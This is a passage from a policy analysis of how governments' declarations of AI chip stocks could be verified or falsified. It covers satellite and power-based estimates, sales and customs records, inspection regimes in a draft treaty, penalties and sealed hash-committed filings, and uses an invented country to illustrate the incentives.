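Rivals that care about AI capability will react to a chip total only as far as they think it measures capability. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it does so only loosely. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has gained roughly seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The compute needed for leading models doubles about every six months, so China would be about 17 months behind if each country's largest training run were proportional to its share of chips and nothing else mattered. Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at only months in 2025. These estimates are rough. Renting chips abroad, concentrating them on fewer projects and copying published methods could all help explain a smaller gap.

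DeepSeek's R1 model is Arnold's main evidence that chip counts are a poor guide to AI capability. DeepSeek developed it in early 2025 for much less than leading American models cost, which the company credited partly to better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised. Since then, a low declaration has probably reassured rivals less, because they know that a modest stock of chips can produce a strong model.

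A count of chips can also overstate the computing power they deliver, as Goldman Sachs found with Huawei's chips. Rivals that know this will discount a large Chinese total, so China would gain less by inflating it.

Rivals can't easily correct for these differences by studying companies' released models. Fudenberg and Koh cite 2026 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the gap between companies' internal and public systems. A government with unreleased models might therefore look weak even after declaring every chip.

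The arguments about rivals' reactions depend to different degrees on compute tracking capability. The argument about a race between a leader and a follower assumes that it does so very closely. If the follower got a third more out of each chip, its 750,000 chips would be worth as much as the leader's million, and two honest declarations would suggest a capability gap that didn't exist. The sabotage argument assumes that rivals take a large stock as a sign of a dangerous project, whether or not it is one. Ruling out secret AI systems by tracking compute requires only that nobody can train a dangerous model without many chips. This is the safest of the three assumptions, but better algorithms keep reducing how many chips are enough.

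## Whether a false figure would be caught

Rivals can try to check a government's declared total. If the government has invented chips, they must show that the chips aren't where it says they are, whereas exposing hidden chips means finding ones it never mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking what a state declares and searching for what it leaves out as separate problems.

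### One visit or a long search

Suppose Lindmark, the invented country, has 95,000 H100-equivalents on its territory but declares 120,000, including 25,000 at a data centre that doesn't exist. If the declaration gives an address, a visit would expose the lie. Scher and colleagues point out that server racks and cooling equipment make a data centre obvious from the inside, so an inspector who finds an empty warehouse needs no further evidence.

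Fictitious chips declared at a real data centre are a little harder to expose than a fictitious data centre, because inspectors have to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspections could start immediately, since they require access but no new technology. Inspectors wouldn't have to open every rack. If a tenth of the racks were empty and an inspector opened 30 at random, the chance of finding all 30 full would be about 4%.

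Suppose Lindmark declares 70,000 and leaves out a real site with 25,000. Visits to the declared sites would find everything in order. If the undeclared site could be in any of 10,000 buildings, 30 random visits would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Inspectors need evidence from satellites, sales records or informants to lead them to the right building.

If Lindmark has declared a list of sites, finding one that isn't on it proves the list false. A bare total is much harder to disprove. If Lindmark declares only a total of 70,000 and a satellite then finds the missing site, the government can say that the total already included it. If it declares only a total of 120,000, inspectors have no address to visit. Outsiders can disprove a bare total only when it is lower than the compute at sites they have already measured or higher than the country could have bought or made.

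### What a data centre looks like from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of large cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Epoch usually learns of a site from news reports or company statements, then uses satellite images to find it and follow its construction. In the United States it also reads permits. Backup generators mostly burn diesel, so owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of the generators they plan to install.

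Images can also show whether a building is working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks each building at the data centre in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had new cooling towers, but Epoch didn't count it because there was no visible water vapour above the towers and a crane still stood over the roof. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch added 22,000 H100-equivalents to its estimate for the site. If a government declared an unfinished building as working compute, outsiders could use images like these to contradict it.

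Images show much less about how full a working building is. For Horinger, Epoch assumed that about 76% of the racks hold equipment, the reported rate for the surrounding district, and estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site. At 60%, the estimate would be 64,000. An inspector could find out the true share in a day.

To estimate a site's size, Epoch counts the cooling units and measures their fans. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the servers and network equipment can use. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had adjusted the model to fit the same data.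 Epoch thinks that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling causes larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

### From electricity to chips

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a Chinese data centre draws 150 megawatts on average. Large AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so this one could draw between 188 and 250 megawatts at its peak. Some of that goes to cooling and other overheads, and the rest, the IT power, runs the computing equipment. Epoch assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power if a company such as Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The IT power would therefore be between 134 megawatts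 (188 ÷ 1.4) and 208 megawatts (250 ÷ 1.2).

Converting a site's power into compute depends on the chips, because some do far more work per megawatt than others. Epoch's estimates for three sites give a rough range. Horinger gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts of IT power, Google's Omaha site gets 199,000 from 237 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Google Omaha*, 2026), and Colossus 2 in Tennessee gets 1,112,000 from 946 megawatts.

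| If the chips are like those at | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger (Huawei chips) | about 480 | 64,000 | 99,000 |
| Omaha (Google chips) | about 840 | 112,000 | 175,000 |
| Colossus 2 (mostly Nvidia chips) | about 1,180 | 157,000 | 245,000 |

An electricity bill could be consistent with between 64,000 and 245,000 H100-equivalents. Uncertainty about the power accounts for a factor of about 1.6 and uncertainty about the chips for a factor of about 2.5, so the agency would learn more from finding out who owns the site than from a better meter reading. If Huawei owns it, the chips are almost certainly Huawei's own and only the first row of the table applies, but if the owner might have bought smuggled Nvidia chips, all the rows remain possible.

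Errors at single sites partly cancel when analysts add up many sites. If Epoch's errors at 25 sites of equal size were independent, the percentage error in the total would be about a fifth of the error at one site. Mistakes shared by all the sites don't cancel. If racks across China were 60% full and analysts assumed 76% everywhere, their national estimate would be 27% too high however many sites they studied. Analysts who had found most of a country's sites could probably expose a government that declared half its true total, but not one that declared nine tenths of it.

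### How small a site outsiders can find

Public tests of how well satellites find data centres are rare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes one, which tested a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis. The test also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake across a whole country.

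The most detailed figures for other methods are judgements. In their 2025 draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking on another country, for different sizes of chip cluster. They didn't test these ratings. A dash means they don't consider the method useful at that size.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – |
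| Power monitoring | very useful | very useful | – | – |
| Sales records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and informants | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

Clymer's results support the first two ratings for satellites. The "somewhat useful" rating at 1,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 1 megawatt, looks generous for a program like his, though a trained analyst might do better. The high rating for inspections at every size applies only once somebody has worked out which building to inspect. An inspector can then recognise 100 chips as easily as 100,000.

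A large site is easier to detect than a small one because it looks more unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. Small sites are also more numerous. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An analyst can study every site in the first group individually, but hardly every site in the second.

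All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out a secret site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, although they expect the larger one to be difficult to hide. Nobody has published a test of this.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents holds about 0.5% of the 1.9 million that China probably had at the end of 2025, so hiding one would barely change the declared total. Hiding a fifth of the stock would take 38 such sites, each with its own staff and suppliers. If each site had only a 1% chance of being exposed in a given year, and the chances were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one was exposed within five years. A small under-declaration would therefore probably go undetected, but the cumulative risk of exposure for a large one grows every year.

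### Sellers, customs records and insiders

Scher and Thiergart think governments should track chips rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, and the size of any single site matters less as developers get better at training one model across several sites. Scher and colleagues add that even a secret state project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

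Sales records can expose hidden chips before anyone finds them. Suppose Nvidia's books show that it sold Lindmark's companies 40,000 H100s, and Lindmark declares 25,000. Even if nobody knows where the other 15,000 are, the government has to explain whether its companies resold them, scrapped them or moved them abroad. The same books would expose invented chips if Lindmark declared 60,000.

Outsiders don't have these books, so Epoch estimates the world's stock from financial reports and analysts' estimates rather than exact sales figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming a company, and about 3.4 million to other owners, including some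 it can't identify. Epoch can trace so many chips partly because a few companies buy most of them. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

A chip that Microsoft owns could be in Iowa or Malaysia, and a national declaration that counts chips by territory depends on which. Customs records help locate chips, and Epoch AI combines them with estimates of domestic production to work out each country's share. Governments compile these records, which makes them weaker as a check on governments. But each shipment should appear in two countries' records, as an export in one and an import in the other. Epoch noticed the possible smuggling through Malaysia because the two countries' records of the same trade disagreed. A country falsifying its imports would need its suppliers to falsify their exports to match.

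Chips that never cross a border, such as those Huawei sells in China, leave no customs record, so a government can overstate or understate how many it has with less risk of being caught than with imported Nvidia chips.

Insiders can expose a state that understates or inflates its compute. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each provide separate evidence of compliance, and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. Governments could start using the three human methods sooner than monitoring devices, many of which do not exist yet. But Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how well the human methods would work, since this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

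A government that inflates its total has less control over who knows the truth than one that hides a site. A government can choose the staff of a secret site for their discretion, and they usually understand that the site is secret. But workers, customers, suppliers and visiting officials can all see the racks at a half-empty data centre. Chinese journalists have already found such centres without help from foreign inspectors.

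### What the public can already check

Epoch AI's public database has grown quickly. When it started in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% (*AI data centers*). By 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. The range is wide because both the compute at the sites and the world total are estimates. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and misses many below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute.

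Epoch's database covers the United States much better than China. The five largest sites by compute are all American, and Epoch estimates that they have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents in total. If Washington declared less than that, anyone could refute it by pointing to those sites. Most of the other sites in the database are American too, although Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to make the coverage more even. The gap is largely due to permits, which many American counties publish online. For the Chinese site at Horinger, Epoch relied on images, company statements and a local government announcement.

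Horinger accounts for only about 4% of China's probable stock at the end of 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* listed only a fifth of the national total in 2024. China could probably declare 1 million H100-equivalents without contradicting any public list of sites, although it would contradict the 2.6 million its own ministry has announced. It could also declare 3 million, since outside estimates of the compute in the country reach 3.6 million. A Chinese total given without a breakdown could therefore be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips in either direction without the public data showing it.

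Intelligence agencies know more than Epoch does, though outsiders don't know how much more. They also have to decide whether to reveal what they know, as Eisenhower had to with the U-2's photographs. An American official who wanted to expose a large Chinese site today could publish a commercial satellite photograph. Evidence about a small site is more likely to come from an agent or an intercepted message, and the official might say nothing to protect the source. A government could then keep declaring the same false total for years to rivals who no longer believed it.

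## How the design of a declaration changes the incentive

Outside checks would probably miss a government that left out a tenth of its chips, so the rules for declarations can't rely only on catching lies and also have to make lying less worthwhile. In the simple model, a false figure depends on *a*, the government's net gain from each extra unit of compute it appears to have, and *k*, what it loses if caught. Checks and penalties change *k*, while rules about who reads the figure and what they may do with it change *a*.

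### The register in the draft treaty

The register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the closest thing to a finished design. A government that joined would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents, bring the chips into declared sites and file a list of them. The list would give the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. The government would have to update the list at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, a new international agency.

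If a declaration has to list each machine and its address, an official must leave out particular machines to understate the total, or invent some to inflate it, and can't simply change the figure by a few per cent.

The short deadline leaves little time to hide chips, but it also makes unintentional omissions almost certain. A timetable in the same draft allows until the second year to register clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, so a list filed on day 120 would probably be incomplete even if everyone cooperated. Scher and colleagues also consider staggered deadlines, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They note that this might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

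### What to count

A fixed counting unit makes it harder to pass off a lie as a different way of counting. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or as 15,824 units of total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules. That measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, so the choice of number format has almost no effect on the count. In Lindmark, the invented country, switching to each chip's shortest format raised the national total from 95,000 to 135,000. In that format the newer chips are four times as fast as an H100, but on numbers half as long, so under the draft's measure each still counts as two H100s and the total stays at 95,000.

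A measure of speed alone doesn't account for memory, so the draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ten of Nvidia's H200s would exceed that threshold, although by speed they count as only ten H100-equivalents.

Choosing a unit of compute is politically contentious. China's domestic chips do less work than their nominal speed implies, and a fixed unit would stop Beijing from counting them at a lower rate. A register that lists chips by type avoids much of this dispute, because readers can convert the list into any unit they prefer.

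The draft also counts idle chips. Broken and surplus chips stay on the register as if they worked until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed. Lindmark would have to list its 10,000 unpowered H100s, and a government facing a cap couldn't reduce its total by unplugging machines. The rule would burden owners, who couldn't scrap or resell parts without permission.

Under the draft, each government declares the chips on its own territory. Lindmark would therefore list the foreign company's data centre but not the H100s that its own companies rent in a neighbouring country. Baker and colleagues would ask both the owners and the users of large clusters to declare them. A rented cluster would then appear in two declarations, and a false one would have to match the other to go unnoticed. But the host would have to disclose its tenants, which a country worried about the November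 export rule would most like to avoid.

### How small a cluster, and how much about it

The threshold for declaring a cluster determines how many chips a government can legally leave undeclared. Baker and colleagues want to cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for months, and they suggest that an even higher threshold might be practical. They count all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, even if they sit in many places, so a government couldn't avoid declaring them by scattering the machines, but it might by splitting their ownership. If the threshold were 5,000 chips, 40 nominally separate companies with 4,900 each could leave 196,000 undeclared.

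*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the more pessimistic assumption that developers will soon be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so rules would have to cover small data centres too. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 responds to the same concern. It leaves much less room for legal omissions but covers far more owners, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. More owners means more late and mistaken forms, which make it easier for a government to pass off a lie as a mistake. The threshold might also have to drop over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, so an equally strict threshold would fall from 16 to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. This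 is one reason their treaty would also restrict research.

A declaration can also cover what the chips are doing, and this changes the incentive more than any threshold does. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use. Ownership declarations describe buildings and machines, while use declarations would contain the models, data and code that AI companies guard most closely. Technology could let a checker test these without reading them. Still, a government that had to supply both declarations on one form might leave out a whole site to protect one model. Separate forms, with ownership first, would avoid this.

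The Oxford and six-layer reports agree that checking use is the harder task. Baker and colleagues break it into claims for inspectors to test, and they look for several independent ways to test each one, including security features inside chips, devices attached to chips and interviews with staff. They think each of their six layers could verify compliance alone if fully built. Harack and colleagues instead sort possible agreements by whether states could verify them. They judge that states could already verify a project in which they pool their computing resources. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need purpose-built checking devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had vetted.

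Their report also notes that satellites and intelligence can show a state in broad terms what another has invested in compute and power, but can't reliably show what the machines calculate. A chip register therefore mainly covers things that rivals can already partly check, while a declaration of use covers secrets that they can't yet check. This gives a government more to gain from lying about use, with less risk of being caught.

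### Totals, site lists and readers

A list of sites is easier to disprove than a bare total, but it also shows an enemy where to strike. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same risk. The 1991 START treaty on strategic arms, for example, came with a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. But both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which most governments with data centres can't do. The draft treaty gives those governments a specific reason to worry, because it presents gathering chips into a few declared sites as a way to make them easier to disable.

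A government could publish its total and file the list in confidence, as states do with their nuclear declarations to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Confidentiality protects addresses, but it can make under-declaration worse. In the original example, the government gained 4 points and lost 10 for each extra unit of compute it appeared to have. Suppose half of the 4 points came from investors and the public, who can't see a confidential filing. The government's net loss per unit would rise from 6 points to 8, and it would declare about 733,000 instead of 800,000. A public filing keeps the gain from investors and the public, and it lets local engineers and journalists contradict the declaration. But some readers may misunderstand it, as the South China Morning Post's readers may have misunderstood China's figure of 1,882 exaflops.

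Confidentiality does most to reduce the incentive to misreport when it keeps the figure from the readers a government fears. The draft treaty does not do this for a state that fears the United States or China, because its technical body must protect the information from outsiders but pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both countries. Malaysia, for example, could keep its register from the press but not from the US government.

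### Keeping the figure away from export control

For a country that imports its chips, fear of the exporting country is probably the strongest reason to under-declare. The United States could weaken that fear by promising not to use declarations as evidence in export cases, and by offering an amnesty for chips that entered a country before a certain date. Under American export law, a company that voluntarily discloses a violation can already receive a lighter penalty, and an amnesty would extend this leniency to a country's whole stock of chips.

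The cut-off date would have to be earlier than Washington's announcement, or smugglers would rush to beat it. Even then, buyers might expect another amnesty later and carry on. An amnesty would also favor companies that broke the rules over those that obeyed them, which makes it hard to sell to the American politicians who have been calling for tighter controls.

Forgiving the buyers of smuggled chips would still leave governments some reason to understate their compute, because serial numbers also reveal the route the chips took. Nvidia could look up the first customer for each declared chip, and investigators could trace the chip from there. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government that still relied on some of those smugglers would lose them by filing an honest list, even if nobody punished it for the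 chips it already had. An amnesty that let governments declare old chips by type and number, without serial numbers, would reduce this loss but give up the best way to check the list.

The draft treaty offers a more thorough remedy. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, and the technical body would track each one, so members would have little need to buy from smugglers. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. This would be a large concession for Washington, which would largely give up its power to deny chips to its main rival in exchange for being able to see how the rival uses them.

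### Where the baseline comes from

If a later quota depends on the compute a government declares, the government has a reason to inflate the figure, as the oil producers may have done with their reserves. An easy remedy is to base the quota on a year that has already ended. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, measured most countries' cuts from their consumption in 1986. Developing countries later received a baseline of 1995 to 1997, which gave them a reason to use or report more in those years. A past baseline stops governments from buying chips just to raise it, but they can still misreport how much compute they had that year.

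Using outside estimates removes the incentive to inflate a declaration, but states could still try to influence or dispute the estimates. A government that wanted a high baseline would have a reason to make half-empty data centres look fully used to analysts, and one that disliked its estimate could refuse to sign. For China, the ministry's total and the highest outside estimate differ by about a million H100-equivalents, a large gap to settle by argument.

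The draft treaty limits training instead of national stocks, so it needs no baseline at first. But it would let its governing council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacing old ones and a modest expansion. If the council shared out those chips according to each country's declared stock, governments would again have an incentive to inflate their declarations. If a fifth of the stock were due for replacement each year, a government that declared 100,000 chips it didn't have could claim 20,000 real ones every year.

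### Suppliers' records and visits

Checks against suppliers' records make it riskier to understate or inflate a declaration. The draft would give national authorities several years of sales records from the firms that make chips and servers, and international inspectors could check samples of those records. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking randomly chosen chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Suppose inspectors pick 300 random serial numbers from Nvidia's records of sales to Lindmark and ask to see those chips. If one chip in a hundred had gone to a secret site, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 was missing. The sample has to come from the seller's list, because a sample from Lindmark's own register could never include a chip that Lindmark left out.

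Some missing chips would have innocent explanations, such as an unrecorded resale, so a single missing chip could only justify a question. The method also fails if the seller answers to the declaring government, as Huawei might to Beijing. The draft deals with this by monitoring chip production, from processors and memory to final assembly, and halting it wherever monitoring isn't possible. Few governments that are building a chip industry to escape dependence on other countries would let foreign monitors into it.

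Inspectors who count the chips at declared sites could also install cameras to make sure none leave, as Scher and Thiergart propose. These routine visits mostly deter over-declaration, while deterring under-declaration requires challenge inspections.

Under the draft, a government would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, and other members could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. The searches matter because 1,000 H100s fit into 125 servers, which a few lorries could carry away overnight. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, enough to follow up good tips but not to search for hidden sites at random.

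The voting rule weakens the threat of a challenge inspection where it is needed most, in the United States and China. They would be the governing council's only initial members, and an inspection would need the consent of both, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council object within 12 hours. Even so, no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Visits can expose military and commercial secrets, and a country that demands one invites the same demand in return.

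### Penalties and corrections

A penalty for only one kind of error pushes honest officials towards the other. If a treaty punished governments for leaving chips out of a declaration but not for declaring too many, a careful ministry would add a margin to its count. The draft's penalties are closer monitoring, sanctions, the surrender of hardware and, as a last resort, attacks on AI facilities. These suit a government that has hidden chips, but a government that declared chips it doesn't have cannot surrender them.

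Other parts of the draft would also discourage inflation. A chip leaves the register only after inspectors have witnessed its destruction, so a government could not remove a chip it had invented without admitting the false declaration. A treaty could strengthen the deterrent by charging members a fee for every declared chip, but honest governments would pay it too and might understate their stock as a result.

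The same penalty for hiding chips and inventing them wouldn't deter both equally if one is easier to detect. If checks exposed three quarters of invented chips but only a quarter of hidden ones, the fine for a hidden chip would have to be three times as large for the expected fines to be equal.

Heavy penalties also make honest officials afraid to correct mistakes. Suppose Lindmark first declared 88,000 H100-equivalents because one operator hadn't returned its form, and found the missing 7,000 a month later. If a correction counted as a violation, the ministry might knowingly leave the wrong figure in place. The draft's 90-day updates give it an opportunity to correct the figure.

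Nuclear accounting shows how to tell a correction from new chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the itemised lists that nuclear facilities file, which give the type, quantity, form and location of their material and any changes since the last report. Inspectors compare these lists with their own measurements. The equivalent for chips would be

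closing stock = opening stock + chips bought or made − chips sent away or destroyed

If Lindmark started the quarter with 88,000 chips, bought 5,000 and destroyed 1,000, it should end with 92,000. If it reports 99,000, it has to explain the other 7,000, and it does so with the operator's late form. A government that had hidden chips would have to produce a similar document for each batch it later admitted to.

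Corrections would have to stop being penalty-free once somebody asks about the chips in question. Otherwise a government could hide a site and, if a satellite found it, call the omission a mistake. For doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification through focused investigations and tighter checks to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. The draft treaty gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days may be too short for a ministry that depends on hundreds of private operators, and a rushed answer could contain new errors.

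### Sealed filings

A government could also commit to a complete list now and reveal it later. It writes the list, adds a long random number and feeds both into a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It publishes only the fingerprint. When it reveals the list and the random number years later, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same fingerprint. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the list or find a different list that produces the same fingerprint. The random number matters most if the filing is only a total, because without it a laptop could find any total up to ten million in seconds by trying every possibility.

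A government can seal the entry for each site separately and open the entries one at a time. Suppose an analyst spots a suspicious building in Lindmark and inspectors ask Lindmark to open the entry for that address. If there is an entry, the inspectors learn about that site and nothing about the others, and if there isn't, Lindmark has been caught leaving the site out. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a scheme of this kind for nuclear declarations in 2019.

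Sealing a declaration weakens a government's fear of alarming rivals or being attacked, because rivals don't see the figure until it is old and many of the chips are obsolete. It also prevents the government from declaring only the sites that rivals have already found, and from claiming later that its total had always included a newly discovered site. The earlier the government seals its declaration, the less it knows about what others have seen.

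The seal proves only that the list hasn't changed. A government can seal a false list as easily as a true one, and it can refuse to open it. Rivals that are worried today get no reassurance until they see some entries. Opening a random tenth of the entries each year would give them some reassurance but would also reveal those addresses. If the list will be used to set a quota, sealing it doesn't weaken the reason to inflate it.

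### The example again

The government in the original example had 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, *a* = −6 and *k* = 3, and declared 800,000. The changes below are also invented, but they show how the designs interact.

Separating the declaration from export enforcement might halve the government's net gain from looking weaker. In that case *a* is −3 and the government declares 900,000. If checks against suppliers' records also double its loss from getting caught, *k* is 6 and it declares 950,000.

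If a future quota is tied to the declared figure, each extra unit declared is worth 9 points, which raises *a* from its starting value of −6 to +3, so the government now wants to look stronger. With *k* for invented chips still at 6, it declares 1,050,000.

| Design | *a* | *k* | Declared total | Net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −6 | 3 | 800,000 | 6 |
| Separate from export enforcement | −3 | 3 | 900,000 | 1.5 |
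| Separate, with supplier checks | −3 | 6 | 950,000 | 0.75 |
| Original, with a quota tied to the figure | +3 | 6 | 1,050,000 | 0.75 |

A fixed penalty becomes more effective as the gain in the last column shrinks. If a lie of any size carried an expected loss of 1 point on top of *k*, the government would still lie in the first two rows but tell the truth in the last two. A modest penalty that would not deter lying on its own can therefore work after other reforms.

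Reforms can also work against each other. If the treaty separated the declared figure from export enforcement and tied a quota to it, *a* would be −3 + 9 = +6, and the government would declare 1,100,000. The exaggeration would double because the government would no longer have a reason to look weak.

In principle, the two motives could cancel. If the baseline gave two thirds of the weight to the government's own figure and one third to an outside estimate, the quota would add only 6 points to *a*, bringing it to zero, and the government would declare 1,000,000. But a treaty has to use the same weights for every government, and a government that started at −3 would end at +3 and over-declare by 50,000. Since no drafter knows each government's motives this precisely, it looks safer to fix the baseline from outside and work on the other motives separately.

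### What needs a treaty

Governments could adopt several of these designs without a treaty. A ministry that already publishes a total could immediately state its counting rule, and two rivals could agree to use the same one. Any government could publish the fingerprint of a sealed list or promise to correct its errors. The United States could decide alone not to use declarations in export cases, though the next administration could reverse that decision unless a law or treaty protected it.

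Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path of this kind. The United States and China would start with limited declarations about chips, then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries could join by reporting, in a standard format, how many data centres they have above an agreed size. Binding limits would come only after these steps.

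Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible for AI and confidential hardware inventories as hardly feasible at present, because inventories need a central body with the power to demand them. In both cases companies would do the reporting, so the ratings apply only roughly to governments. Her voluntary version is based on a nuclear scheme in which states report extra details, such as trade in uranium concentrate, on top of declarations they are already obliged to make. A compute scheme would lack the advantage of existing mandatory declarations.

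Quotas, a right of entry for inspectors, and penalties for understating or inflating all require a treaty or some other binding agreement. Supplier checks are possible without one, but they would work against only some countries, because Washington can already ask Nvidia for its records while no foreign government can demand Huawei's. Invited visits can show that chips exist but can't rule out hidden ones, because the host decides which buildings its guests see. Singapore, for example, could show American officials the chips in its data centres without showing them every site.

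A voluntary measure also lets a government say nothing, which is less risky than lying. Chinese laboratories did this when they stopped submitting results to the TOP500. Rivals can't tell from a government's silence whether to raise or lower their estimate of its compute, because it might be withholding a total that is embarrassingly small or one that is alarmingly large. In contrast, a company that won't publish its profits probably has poor ones, since economists have long argued that silence is revealing when everyone knows which kind of news people would want to hide.
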